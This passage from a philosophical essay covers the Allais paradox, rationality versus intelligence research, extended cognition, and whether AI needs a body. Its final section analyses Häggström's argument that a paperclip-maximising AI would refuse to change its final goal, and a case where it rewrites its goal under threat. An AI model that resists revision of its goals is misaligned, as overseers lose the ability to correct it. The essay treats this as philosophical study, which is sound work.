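$$0.01\,u(0) + 0.10\,u(5) > 0.11\,u(1)$$

This is the opposite of the earlier result. The proof doesn't depend on particular values, so her choices can't be explained by caution or by her fifth million being worth less to her than her first. She has violated the independence axiom. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D, so by that axiom they should not affect either choice, and without them the two choices are identical.

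The statistician Leonard Savage, who gave expected-utility theory its standard subjective form, admitted that he had at first preferred A and D. After arranging the gambles in a table like this one, he decided he had made a mistake and switched to C. Others have defended his original preferences. Someone who gets nothing after turning down a certain million may feel much worse than someone who gets nothing from a long shot. If these are different outcomes, *u*(0) doesn't stand for the same thing in both inequalities, and the contradiction disappears. As with Ann's fruit, whether the preferences are irrational depends on which differences between outcomes are worth caring about.

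In *Discrepancies Between Normative and Descriptive Models of Decision Making*, Stanovich and West (1999) examined whether more able and more reflective people chose as disputed norms prescribe. They drew on Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky's principle that people who understand a norm better are more likely to follow it. If more able and more reflective people do follow a norm, that is some evidence for it, but not proof, since able people can share a mistake.

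This test doesn't support expected-utility theory on the Allais paradox. In *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, Stanovich and West (2008) report seven studies in which many biases had no correlation with cognitive ability. These biases include certainty effects, in which people violate the theory's axioms by giving extra weight to a sure thing. This could mean that intelligence doesn't protect people from this error, or that the effect isn't an error. The correlations alone don't favour either reading, so Stanovich's case is stronger where hardly anyone disputes the right answer, as in the bat-and-ball problem.

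### How much rational thinking overlaps with ability

Some probabilistic and scientific reasoning tasks do correlate with intelligence, and Stanovich and West report that these correlations typically range from 0.20 to 0.35. One such task tests for denominator neglect, which leads people to prefer 8 chances in 100 to 1 in 10 because 8 is the bigger number. Another tests for probability matching. If a light is randomly red 70 per cent of the time and green the rest, the best strategy is to guess red every time, which is right 70 per cent of the time. Many people instead guess red on 70 per cent of trials and are right 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58).

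Myside bias, the tendency to favour evidence and arguments for one's own opinions, was almost independent of ability. Stanovich's group divided a large number of university students into higher-ability and lower-ability groups and compared their views on 15 policy questions. The higher-ability students were no less biased on any of them.

However, the result depends on the study's design. Framing effects occur when people choose differently because the same outcomes are described differently. For example, a person may approve a plan when she reads that it will save 600 of 1,200 endangered animals, but reject it when she reads that 600 will die. In a between-subjects study, each participant reads only one description, and the correlation between framing effects and ability almost disappears, according to Stanovich and West. This fits the three-level theory, because participants who never see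 the two descriptions together have no cue to stop and check. With this design, researchers also can't tell whether any individual is biased. They can only compare the size of the effect in groups of different ability, and a modest difference between groups is easy to miss.

University students also vary less in ability than the general population, which makes correlations smaller. *Individual Differences in Adult Decision-Making Competence* (Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff, 2007) used a more varied sample of 360 adults and combined several decision tasks into one score. The tasks covered framing, overconfidence, consistency of probability judgements, knowledge of social norms, following a stated decision rule, and ignoring money already spent. The score had a correlation of 0.61 with Raven's matrices, a standard test of reasoning with abstract patterns, according to *Adult - Decision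 Making Competence*, an entry in the UBC Sauder business school's collection of decision tests.

A critic can object that this overlap is too large for decision competence to count as a separate ability. Parts of an intelligence test often correlate no more strongly than this with each other. Measurement error also makes the observed correlation lower than the true one. If both tests had a reliability of 0.8 (an ordinary value, chosen for illustration), an observed correlation of 0.61 would imply a true correlation of about 0.61 / 0.8 = 0.76.

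Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, used a method meant to remove this error. They gave 331 people of widely varying ability four tests of rational thinking and ten tests of fluid intelligence (reasoning about new problems), working memory and attention control. They estimated a correlation of 0.54 between what the four tests had in common and what the ten had in common. Squaring this gives 0.29, so on their estimate people's differences in general intelligence account for under a third of their differences in rational thinking. This is good evidence that the two are not the same, but four tests are a small basis for measuring rationality, and not all of them shared the common factor.

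Attention control fully explained the link between working memory and rationality in this study, and partly explained the link with fluid intelligence. Attention control is the ability to override an automatic response, so this result agrees with Stanovich's claim that rational thinking depends on the algorithmic mind. It is less clear whether a separate disposition to override explains the rest. Burgoyne and colleagues mention this as one of several possibilities, another being lack of knowledge. They also describe a 2018 experiment by Valerie Thompson and others in which more able people were more likely to give the right answer intuitively. Some of them may not need to override anything, because practice has made the right method automatic.

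In 2016, Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak published a much broader test, the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking (CART), which has 20 subtests. Scattered Thoughts' *notes on the rationality quotient toward a test of rational thinking* (2017) reports that a short version, covering only probabilistic, statistical and scientific reasoning, correlated at 0.79 with the remaining subtests. The short version also contributed independently to prediction when the analysis included cognitive ability and open-minded thinking, which suggests some unity in rational thinking beyond what ability explains. Stanovich told Hale (2016) in an interview that the aim had been to show such a test was possible, and that turning it into a standardised measure would take more work.

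He and West also expect rationality to be "multifarious", with many loosely connected components. This protects their theory from the finding that scores on some rationality tests don't correlate, but it makes a single rationality quotient harder to defend. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection to adding up performance in different environments applies to such a quotient too, since someone has to decide how much weight to give resistance to framing relative to knowledge of probability.

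### Does consistent choice pay?

If rational thinking matters apart from intelligence, people who are better at it should do better in life than others of equal intelligence. Bruine de Bruin and colleagues tested this with the same 360 adults, aged 18 to 88, recruited through social-service and other community organisations in Pittsburgh. Participants did the decision tasks and reported which of 41 bad outcomes, from sunburn blisters to bankruptcy, they had experienced, most of them over the past ten years. If an outcome depended on having had the opportunity, the researchers counted it only for people who had, so missing a flight, for instance, did not count for someone who had never taken one.

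Decision competence correlated at 0.29 with avoiding these outcomes. UBC Sauder's *Decision Outcome Inventory (DOI)* reports correlations of only 0.13 for Raven's matrices and 0.15 for reading comprehension. Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff (2020) report in *Decision-Making Competence* that the link between competence and outcomes remained after controlling for both tests, socio-economic status and demographic characteristics.

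The effect is small, since a correlation of 0.29 accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation. Poverty is also hard to separate from competence. Parker, Bruine de Bruin and Fischhoff (2015), in *Negative decision outcomes are more common among people with lower decision-making competence*, found a correlation of −0.52 between competence and low socio-economic status, which they inferred from the organisation that referred each participant. This measure is too rough to fully remove the effects of poverty. A few bad outcomes, including running up over $5,000 in credit card debt and getting lost while driving, were more common among more competent people. Participants also reported their own outcomes, so the results depend on their memory and honesty.

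Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013) used a purer measure of consistency and a more objective outcome in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, which the *American Economic Review* published the following year. They recruited 1,182 Dutch adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each participant chose 25 times how to divide points between two accounts, knowing that the computer would pay out only one account and that each was equally likely. The exchange rate between the accounts changed every time. At the end, the computer picked one of the 25 rounds and paid participants 25 cents a point.

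Such choices can conflict. Suppose that in one round a participant could have 100 blue points, 50 red points, or any mixture at the rate of two blue points for one red. She takes 20 blue and 40 red. In another round the rate is reversed, and she takes 40 blue and 20 red. In the first round, 40 blue and 20 red would have used only 80 per cent of her budget, so her choice shows that she prefers 20 blue and 40 red. In the second round, 20 blue and 40 red would have used only 80 per cent, so her choice shows the opposite preference. No utility function can represent both choices. Her consistency score would be 0.8, because her budgets would have to shrink to 80 per cent to remove the conflict. The average score in the experiment was 0.881, where 1 is perfect.

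Choi and colleagues compared the wealth of 517 households with the consistency score of the person who managed each household's finances. A score one standard deviation higher went with about 18 per cent more wealth, with estimates ranging from 15 to 19 per cent, after adjusting for income, education, occupation, age and household structure. The estimate hardly changed when the researchers also adjusted for attitudes to risk, conscientiousness, earlier income or expected lifespan. Consistency correlated at only 0.19 with scores on a three-question test that includes the bat-and-ball problem, and it still predicted wealth, though somewhat less strongly, after adjusting for those scores.

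This is impressive for 25 small choices on a screen, but it doesn't show that consistency makes people richer, because managing a lot of money might make people more consistent. The wealth figures were also self-reported, and the margin of error is wide.

Perfect consistency in this experiment is also a much weaker requirement than expected-utility maximisation. The choices need only fit some complete and transitive ranking of the gambles. Someone who always puts every point in the blue account gets a perfect score, even though putting them all in the red account would often win her more with the same probability. So can someone with Allais's preferences, because preferring A to B and D to C involves no cycle. Choi and colleagues report that many participants' choices fitted disappointment aversion, a theory in which people dislike falling short of what they expected. The economist Faruk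 Gul proposed it in 1991 as an alternative to expected utility that could accommodate Allais's preferences.

A stricter score also penalised people for putting more points in the more expensive account. This score had no detectable relation to wealth once the analysis controlled for the ordinary score, though the estimate was imprecise. The study therefore gives some support to the view that coherent preferences are associated with doing well, but none to the claim that people do better by satisfying the independence axiom. It also compares individuals within one rich country, so it does not show why the human species has been so successful.

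### Müller and Stanovich

Much of the disagreement between Stanovich and Müller is about words. In Project Syndicate's *Rationality versus Intelligence*, Stanovich says rationality includes adopting appropriate goals, acting well on them, and having well-supported beliefs. Müller treats the ability to adopt appropriate goals as part of general intelligence.

| What a person does | Stanovich's classification | Müller's classification |
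|---|---|---|
| Solves problems on a test | Intelligence | Instrumental intelligence |
| Chooses good means to her goals | Instrumental rationality | Instrumental intelligence |
| Stops to check whether she has understood the problem | Rationality | General intelligence, through metacognition |
| Asks whether her goals are worth having | Rationality, in the broad sense | General intelligence, through normative metacognition |

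Psychologists don't use "rationality" and "intelligence" consistently enough for their usage to settle which is the wider notion. Gignac and Szodorai quote David Wechsler, who created widely used IQ tests and included the capacity "to think rationally" in his definition of intelligence. Stanovich and West argue that the tests don't measure the rational thinking such definitions include. Müller could agree with them entirely, because he doesn't use "general intelligence" to mean an IQ score.

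They may still disagree on the factual question of whether better problem-solving brings better reflection. Müller and Cannon suggest that an agent able to think its way out of a narrow task would also be able to question its goals. Stanovich's results show that people who can reason well may not be inclined to use that ability against their own opinions. If abler students are no more impartial about evidence on public policy, it would be rash to assume that they are more willing to doubt their deepest aims. This is indirect evidence against expecting greater ability to improve an agent's goals, although Müller and Cannon's claim is about what agents can do, and the students' bias may only show what students usually do.

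Direct evidence would require a measure of how well people reflect on their goals. Researchers could then test whether it correlates with ability, rational thinking or neither. But there is no agreed right answer to whether a goal is worth having. Gignac and Szodorai require such an answer for every item on an intelligence test, and the rational-thinking tasks depend on similar standards of logic, probability or consistency.

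## The view that bodies, tools and surroundings are part of intelligence

People normally have to take intelligence tests without notes, a calculator or a friend to ask. This makes sense if intelligence is in a person's head, because outside help would distort the measurement. But if such help can be part of a person's intelligence, the tests measure only some of that intelligence.

The causal claim is that bodies, tools and surroundings help people think, while the constitutive claim is that they are parts of the thinking. Coffee may help a mathematician finish a proof, but nobody counts it as part of her reasoning. It is harder to say whether the page on which she does her algebra is part of her reasoning.

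Hardly anyone disputes the causal claim, though it is easy to underestimate. Many people who can multiply 4,736 by 892 on paper can't do it in their heads. Müller argues that even seeing in depth depends on movement, because the retina is a flat sheet and a person gets the impression of a three-dimensional world by moving her eyes and body. Clark and Chalmers (1998) add in *The extended mind* that human brains evolved and develop in surroundings they can rely on. A child who learns arithmetic with a pencil develops a brain suited to working with one, so we can't find out what her brain contributes just by taking the pencil away.

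The causal claim might be enough to explain why humans have done so well, but only the constitutive claim is about what intelligence is.

### A machine that walks without a controller

In 1990 the engineer Tad McGeer described a machine that walks down a gentle slope with no motor, sensor or computer. Each leg swings forward like a pendulum while the machine pivots over the other. The machine loses some energy at every footfall and regains it by moving downhill. If a small push speeds it up, it loses more energy at the next few footfalls and settles back into its usual gait. The shape and weight of the legs keep the gait steady, a task that an engineer might otherwise have given to a program.

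This is good evidence for the causal claim, because it shows how much a well-shaped body can reduce a controller's work. It doesn't support the constitutive claim by itself, because the machine has no thoughts that its legs could be part of. It can only walk down slopes of about the right steepness. Its ability to recover from a push doesn't show intelligence either, since a marble in a bowl also returns to its place when pushed.

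A defender of the constitutive claim could answer that legs become part of cognition in an animal whose brain relies on them. The argument then depends on how the brain and the legs work together, so we need an example that has a brain.

### Turning a shape to see where it fits

In the computer game Tetris, the player turns and shifts falling shapes to fill complete rows. Kirsh and Maglio (1994), in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, asked why players turn the shapes so much. A shape with four orientations should need an average of 1.5 quarter turns if it is equally likely to appear and to land in any of them. Players made more turns than that, even though the game penalises slow play.

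Kirsh and Maglio explain some of the turns as epistemic actions, meaning physical actions that make thinking faster, easier or more reliable. Pragmatic actions, by contrast, bring a person physically closer to her goal. A player who turns a shape on the screen doesn't have to imagine it turned. Turning a shape by 90 degrees on the screen took as little as 300 milliseconds, including the 200 that Kirsh and Maglio allowed for choosing the key. They estimated that imagining the same turn takes 800 to 1,200 milliseconds. At the game's starting speed, a shape falls one row every 200 milliseconds, so an imagined turn would take about five of the screen's 30 rows and a physical one only one and a half.

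The real gap is probably smaller. The estimate for imagined turns comes from a pilot study in which three players pressed a button to report whether two shapes shown side by side were the same or mirror images. Kirsh and Maglio plotted the average response times on a scale from 0.6 to 1.3 seconds, for shapes up to 180 degrees apart, so a half turn added at most about 0.7 seconds, and a quarter turn about half as much. The rest of the time presumably went on looking at the shapes, comparing them and pressing the button.

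Other observations support the explanation without relying on these timings. A new shape comes into view row by row, and turning it early can reveal the hidden part 150 to 300 milliseconds sooner. Players were more likely to do this when neither the visible part nor its column showed which shape was coming. In interviews, none of them reported noticing that different shapes start in different columns.

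Players also sometimes moved a shape to the side wall and back before dropping it, apparently to check that they had the right column. Ordinary drops averaged between 13 and 16 rows, depending on the player's skill, while drops after a trip to the wall averaged 19 or 20. This fits the explanation that the trip is a check, since the column is harder to judge from higher up.

Maglio and Kirsh, in *Epistemic Action Increases With Skill*, reported that better players make a larger share of moves that they later undo, but Destefano, Lindstedt and Gray (2011), in *Use of Complementary Actions Decreases with Expertise*, disputed this. Experts may eventually know the shapes so well that they no longer need the help these moves provide, but that wouldn't show that learners don't use it.

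Clark and Chalmers used Tetris to argue for the constitutive claim. They imagine one person who turns the shapes in her mind, a second who presses a button to turn them on screen, and a third whose brain implant turns them as fast as the button does. Most people would count the implant's work as part of the third person's thinking. The button does the same job, so anyone who treats it differently needs a reason other than its being outside the skull. Clark and Chalmers generalise this into the principle that a process outside the head is cognitive if we would call it cognitive without hesitation when it happened inside.

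### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers then extend the argument from processes to beliefs, a step that the philosopher Gertler considers more contentious. In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and always carries a notebook, in which he writes down everything he learns. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook, and goes to 53rd Street.

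We say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it, because the information was in her memory, ready for use. Clark and Chalmers argue that the same is true of Otto, since his notebook does for him what memory does for her. They reject the alternative view, that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook, because it adds a needless step to the explanation of nearly everything he does. It would be like explaining Inga's walk by her beliefs about her own memory.

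They don't count every written record as a belief. Otto's notebook has four features that matter:

- He rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant.
- He can get at the information easily.
- He trusts what he reads without further thought.
- He endorsed the information when he wrote it down.

Clark and Chalmers are less sure that the last of these conditions is necessary. The internet, as most people used it in 1998, did not meet several of the conditions. But they see no reason in principle why another person couldn't serve the same function as the notebook, and suggest that a waiter at a favourite restaurant might store a regular customer's beliefs about her favourite meals.

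Many of the obvious objections to Otto's case apply to Inga as well. Otto loses access to his notebook in the shower, much as Inga loses access to her memory when she is asleep. Someone could steal the notebook, but a surgeon could also damage Inga's brain. Looking at a page is slower than remembering, but a person with an unusually slow memory still has beliefs.

### Does a close connection make something a part?

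Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa wrote the chapter "Defending the Bounds of Cognition" in Menary's collection *The Extended Mind* (2010). Their best-known charge is that defenders of extended cognition mistake coupling for constitution. Two things are coupled if each affects the other, but that doesn't make one part of the other. Adams and Aizawa mock the inference by asking why a pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4 and answering that it was coupled to a mathematician.

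The charge is fair against one of Clark and Chalmers's arguments. They say that a person and a tool that affect each other form a system, and that removing the tool makes the system perform worse, just as removing part of the brain would. Removing the mathematician's coffee might also worsen performance. But the comparison with Inga also depends on the notebook doing what her memory does, so a critic has to find some important respect in which it doesn't.

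Adams and Aizawa point to two differences between Otto's notebook and human memory. They think at least some brain states have meaning without any convention, whereas the marks in a notebook mean something only because people have agreed to use them that way. Human memory also has characteristic patterns that the notebook lacks. For example, people recall the first and last items on a list better than those in the middle, while Otto can read the middle of a page as easily as the top.

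Clark and Chalmers would call these differences shallow. They are if we want to explain why Otto walked to 53rd Street, but a psychologist looking for general laws of memory could hardly ignore them, because she would learn very little about forgetting by studying notebooks together with brains.

The philosopher Robert Rupert has developed an alternative he calls embedded cognition. On this view, people's thinking depends on their surroundings much more than psychologists used to assume, but it takes place inside the person. Embedded cognition explains the Tetris results equally well, because a player who turns a shape to get a better look is using the screen, whether or not the screen is part of her mind. It also makes it easier to identify what stays the same when she switches from the game to a calculator.

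The choice between Rupert's embedded view and Clark and Chalmers's view therefore depends on which way of describing people is more useful, and no experiment with Tetris or notebooks seems able to decide that. There is strong evidence that bodies, tools and surroundings affect thinking, but it gives little reason to prefer the claim that they are part of thinking to Rupert's claim that thinking only depends on them.

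### Agents in contexts

In *Extended Intelligence*, Barack and Jaegle (2022) define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks successfully. They argue that this disposition belongs to an agent together with a context, rather than to the agent alone. The context may include tools, other people, language and the layout of a city.

Barack and Jaegle start with a battery, a wire and a socket, which together will light any bulb screwed into the socket. No one or two of these parts could do it, so the disposition to light bulbs belongs to all three together. They then tell a new version of Otto's story, about three people with Alzheimer's disease. Otto now has no notebook, but he eventually reaches his museum because Manhattan's regular street grid limits how badly he can get lost. Notto has a notebook and gets there more reliably. Wotto has lost his phone in the woods and can't find his way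 back to his car. They reason that if an agent alone could have the disposition to navigate, Wotto would be able to navigate in the woods.

One objection to this reasoning is that we attribute fragility to a glass alone, even though it breaks only if something hits it. Wotto may likewise have a disposition to find his way around cities with a street grid, but have no chance to show it among trees.

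Barack and Jaegle discuss the related problem, which they call profound, of separating the parts of an intelligent system from things it merely requires. A plant, for example, needs carbon dioxide to produce oxygen, but carbon dioxide isn't part of the plant. They propose that something in the context counts as a part only if the system couldn't perform the task without it and it isn't also present across other types of task. Oxygen fails the second condition, because Otto needs it for tennis and mathematics as well as for navigation.

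Clark and Chalmers count the original Otto's notebook as part of his mind because he relies on it constantly. But by Barack and Jaegle's test, constant use across all sorts of tasks would count against the notebook, and against language too. A brain would also fail the test, and Barack and Jaegle exempt it only by assuming the agent from the start.

Barack and Jaegle's argument is more convincing as a warning about comparing intelligence across contexts. They imagine Fred, a master maker of stone axes in the Middle Palaeolithic, and George, who pushes buttons in an automated factory in the year 3000. George produces far better tools with much less effort. He would easily beat Fred on a modern aptitude test but do very badly on a test of the skills Fred's world requires. Barack and Jaegle infer that measures of intelligence are always relative to an agent and a context, and that strictly general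 artificial intelligence is impossible. In their view, averaging over many environments, as Legg and Hutter do, only sets another particular task.

We can accept that performance depends on context without treating the context as part of the performer. For example, a runner's speed depends on the surface, and we can report her times on grass and on sand without counting either surface as part of her.

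Müller argues that if intelligence is relative to an environment, we can increase it by changing either the agent or the environment. People have done both. They teach their children, and they have made roads, steering wheels, maps and road signs to help travellers get where they want to go. They now do something similar for machines by fitting cars with computer interfaces and satellite positioning. Müller adds that such changes also alter how people think and live, perhaps for the worse.

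### Losing one's legs

A new road sign helps drivers reach the next town, but it sounds odd to say that the sign made them more intelligent. *Disentangling Competence and Intelligence*, a post on an internet forum, describes an agent that loses its legs and can then achieve fewer goals in many environments, although its cognitive abilities are unchanged. By Legg and Hutter's informal definition, the agent seems to have become less intelligent, which sounds just as odd.

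The post avoids this by calling the ability to achieve goals "competence". An agent's competence depends on its senses, limbs, memory and processing speed, as well as its intelligence. The post defines intelligence as the process that builds and improves the agent's understanding. An agent that goes blind in one eye becomes less competent, and uses its intelligence to adjust. The post concedes that there may be no fact about which of these factors deserves the name "intelligence". Müller, by contrast, says that a system with fewer options for finding food is less intelligent.

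If the forager breaks a leg, she brings home less food. But she can still tell her sister which patch to visit, and when the leg heals she does as well as before without learning anything new. These are good reasons to say that she was equally intelligent throughout.

Otto also recovers when he gets his notebook back, but without it he can't tell anyone where the museum is. So one can deny that legs are part of a person's intelligence and still take seriously the idea that the notebook is part of Otto's memory. Whether someone can still give advice is an imperfect test, since a pianist may be unable to explain how she plays a difficult passage, but it separates the cases better than whether performance drops.

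### Bodies and tools as available actions

A utility theorist can reply that none of this requires a new theory. Bodies and tools change what an agent can do, so they change the rows of her table. A canoe adds a row for an island the forager couldn't reach before, and a broken leg removes the row for a distant patch.

Tools for thinking count as ways of getting information, and their value is calculated in the same way as memory's. Suppose that the forager, instead of trying to recall last season's harvest, reads notches she cut in a stick at the time. If the notches are right 80 per cent of the time and take as long to read as the harvest took to recall, their net value is 0.5 units, the same as for a memory that is right 80 per cent of the time.

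Kirsh and Maglio tested this reply against their own results, and much of it held up. Players turned a shape early when the turn would tell them most, and moved it to the wall when they had most to gain and least to lose by checking. We can explain why it is rational for a good player to move a shape away from where she wants it only if we count the value of information.

But they think a simple cost-benefit model can't quantify the benefit. An economist can estimate the value of another visit to a camera shop from how prices vary, without knowing how the shopper thinks. Estimating the value of a turn half a second after a shape appears, however, requires knowing what the player has already noticed and which placements she is considering. The utility theorist can accept this and build those details into the model, as resource-rational theorists do. Utility theory then provides the form of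 the explanation, while most of the content comes from research on perception and attention.

The theory also doesn't specify what counts as part of the agent. Otto's situation just before he opens his notebook can be described in two ways. If the notebook is part of him, he already assigns a high probability to the museum being on 53rd Street, and opening the notebook is a kind of remembering. If it isn't, his probability is spread over many streets, and he opens the notebook to gather evidence. He looks and then walks to 53rd Street under both descriptions, so a utility theorist can use either and has no grounds within the theory for preferring one.

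McGeer's walking machine is a harder case, because it has no options to choose between. Its designer may have chosen its legs by comparing expected utilities, and natural selection shaped the legs of animals, but neither process is a choice by the walker. A utility theorist can reasonably deny that this kind of walking is intelligent, but she should then accept that some of what bodies contribute to success is not the result of choosing well.

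Listing tools as available actions doesn't explain how they became available, either. Once the forager knows she can record a harvest in notches, she can use the theory to work out when it is worth doing. But somebody first had to think of it, and most people learn such ideas from others, through cumulative culture.

### What systems trained on text show

AI systems that learned largely from text offer a way to test whether intelligence needs a body. In a commentary in *Nature* in early 2026, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argued that current systems already have general intelligence. They started from a common definition, different from Müller and Cannon's, on which a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can.

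In their commentary, Chen and colleagues regard the demand for a body as a bias in favour of humans. They argue that people would credit a bodiless alien who spoke to us by radio, or a brain in a vat, with intelligence. The physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and his physical limitations did not make him less intelligent. The philosophy blog Daily Nous discussed the commentary in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, and one of several critical replies to that post quotes the passage on bodies.

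In a reply on Daily Nous, Will Conner called the charge of bias unfair, since many people who think intelligence requires a body are willing to call some molluscs intelligent. As he understands their view, intelligence depends on getting feedback from one's surroundings and adapting to it. He also pointed out that Hawking had a human body. Daniel Story noticed that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but then call it biased to include the human ability to control movement.

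One can answer Story's objection by deciding that controlling one's movements isn't a cognitive task, though the Tetris players suggest that the line between movement and cognition is hard to draw. The Hawking example has a further weakness. He fell ill at about 21, so it shows that great intelligence can survive the loss of movement, but not that it could have developed without any movement. Language models raise a similar difficulty, because they learned from people who had bodies. A model can explain how to carry a full cup upstairs because many people have carried cups and written about it. The success of these models is evidence against the claim that every intelligent system needs its own body, but it isn't evidence that intelligence could have arisen in a world where nothing had a body.

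Poth, Tjøstheim and Stephens (2025), in *Rethinking intelligent behaviour through the lens of accurate prediction*, give the body a more specific role. They hold that biological intelligence consists in predicting accurately enough to control what happens in changing surroundings. An organism has to adapt its general knowledge to its current situation, and direct physical experience helps it do so. For example, someone who knows that ice is slippery still has to feel how slippery a particular path is before she can adjust her steps. Poth and colleagues say that large language models are impressive at abstract prediction but have trouble transferring knowledge to new contexts.

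Even where models' weaknesses are real, the lack of a body may not be the cause. Most models also stop updating their internal settings after training, and learn from a very uneven sample of situations. A fairer test would compare two systems with the same design and a similar amount of training, one taught by handling objects and the other from descriptions. Weaknesses in any one generation of models are also a poor guide to what is possible. In another reply on Daily Nous, David Duffy quotes a 2025 paper that attributes language models' limited spatial reasoning to their reliance on mainly one medium. He points out that developers are already building models that work with several media, and suspects that the weakness may disappear, as chatbots' earlier trouble with arithmetic did.

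Conner's point about feedback still holds despite these doubts, but feedback doesn't require limbs. A coding agent, an AI system that writes and tests software, can run a program, detect a failure and change the code. One could call the computer it operates its body. In that sense, any agent that acts has a body, and the claim that intelligence needs a body gives no special importance to limbs.

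## Whether a utility maximiser could have reason to change its final goals

An agent that can improve its tools may also be able to change what it wants, as people seem to do. Since university, Helen, an accountant, has wanted to become a partner in her firm, and she would still want it even if it brought her no more money or respect. While training the firm's apprentices, she begins to doubt that partnership is worth wanting, and she leaves to teach mathematics.

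Müller and Cannon think that an AI with general intelligence could come to reject a terrible goal. In a reply from the same year, Häggström agrees that a superintelligent AI could reflect on its final goal, but argues that it would rarely or never have a reason to give that goal up.

### Judging a new goal by the old one

Häggström rejects two of the replies that Müller and Cannon anticipated. He argues that a superintelligence must be able to reflect on its goals, because by definition it can do any kind of thinking that people can. If it revised a goal, it would also act on the new one, because AI researchers use "goal" to mean whatever a system acts to achieve. He thinks how often it would reflect on its final goal is an open question that may depend on its design, and his main argument is about revising that goal.

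If an AI whose only goal is to maximise the number of paperclips considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal, it needs a criterion for comparing goals. Since it hasn't changed its goal yet, its criterion is still the number of paperclips. Switching would lead to fewer paperclips in most situations, so it keeps its current goal.

This argument depends on how the agent evaluates the future. Suppose a machine can make 10 paperclips today and 10 tomorrow. If it changes its goal tonight to making cakes, it will make 50 cakes and no paperclips tomorrow. For simplicity, assume a cake is worth as much to a cake-maker as a paperclip is to a paperclip-maker.

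| How the machine scores its options | Keep the paperclip goal | Switch to cakes tonight |
|---|---|---|
| By today's goal, over both days | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 + 0 = 10 |
| By whichever goal it has each day | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 + 50 = 60 |
| By today's output alone | 10 | 10 |

A machine that scores today and tomorrow by today's goal will keep that goal. One that scores each day by the goal it has that day will switch, and would score even higher by adopting a goal that it can't fail to achieve. One that considers only today has no preference. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), by Tom Everitt, Daniel Filan, Mayank Daswani and Marcus Hutter, proves general versions of the first two results, and calls agents of the second kind hedonistic. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) also shows that an agent won't choose to modify its utility function if it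 judges the change by its current one.

Expected-utility maximisers normally belong in the first row, because their utilities attach to whole outcomes, and the outcome of today's choice includes tomorrow's paperclips. But *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, which discusses Totschnig's work, states that the agent must also be intelligent enough to predict that an action will alter its utility function. A less intelligent maximiser might change its goal by accident.

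In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow supports a weaker conclusion that leaves room for exceptions. He finds that instrumental rationality biases agents with randomly selected basic desires towards choices that preserve those desires.

### An ultimatum about paperclips

Häggström himself describes one exception. A more powerful AI that wants to preserve ecosystems captures the paperclip maximiser and reads its goal in its source code. It orders the maximiser to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal. If the maximiser refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. If the maximiser agrees, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, the size of Sweden's highest mountain, Kebnekaise. The maximiser works out that agreeing leads to more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal.

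The formal results do not cover this case because the captor responds to the goal itself. In Everitt and colleagues' model, an agent's surroundings respond only to what the agent does, so a new goal makes a difference only by changing the agent's later actions. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* presents cases of goal change as counterexamples only to the strong version of the thesis, because they depend on the AI's environment.

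Whether the maximiser gives in to the threat may also depend on its decision theory. Häggström notes that it gives in under both classical approaches, whether it judges acts by what they would cause or by what they would be evidence for. Under functional decision theory, a newer and more controversial approach, it seems the maximiser would refuse. An agent using this theory considers what would follow if its decision procedure gave a certain answer, including what others would predict, and others have little reason to threaten an agent that predictably refuses.

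Nobody threatened Helen, and she didn't leave accountancy to bring about more partnerships. If she really changed a final goal, this exception doesn't cover the change.

### Considering a thought and concluding that it is true

Müller and Cannon complained that their imaginary Go program could supposedly think of killing everyone to improve its chances, but could not think that killing everyone has negative utility. In reply, Häggström calls a proposition weakly accessible to an agent that can consider whether it is true, and strongly accessible if the agent can also conclude that it is true. Anything we can consider is weakly accessible to a superintelligence. But greater intelligence can make a false proposition, such as "The moon is made of green cheese", less strongly accessible, because an intelligent agent avoids believing falsehoods.

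The claim that killing everyone has negative utility could be false in the same way. Häggström argues that for a program that cares only about winning at Go, "negative utility" means fewer wins. If killing everyone left the number of wins unchanged, doing so would have zero utility, and the program would be intelligent enough to recognise this.

That answer doesn't address Müller and Cannon's question, which was whether the program could reach an ethical conclusion. If the program denies that killing everyone would make it lose games of Go, it hasn't denied an ethical claim. When Helen decides that teaching is better than being a partner, she doesn't mean that it gives her more of what she wanted at university.

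Häggström has a better answer for readers who reject his definition. Suppose the proposition means that killing everyone would reduce the world's total of pleasure minus suffering. The program could work out that this is true, but its desire to win at Go gives it no reason to care.

Häggström adds that people may be more flexible than such a program because they are confused. They have no clear view of their final goals, if they have any, so they try out various goals until one suits them. He compares the single-minded AI to a drug addict who robs his mother to pay for heroin. But many addicts wish they didn't want heroin, so they have at least one goal that conflicts with getting it. The paperclip maximiser has no such conflict, so it is hard to learn much about it from any human being.

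### What would defeat the reply

A program that learned a moral truth might come to care about it if moral truths had a special power to move those who know them. Häggström names three conditions that must hold together:

- There are objective moral truths, as moral realists believe.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows them will act on them.

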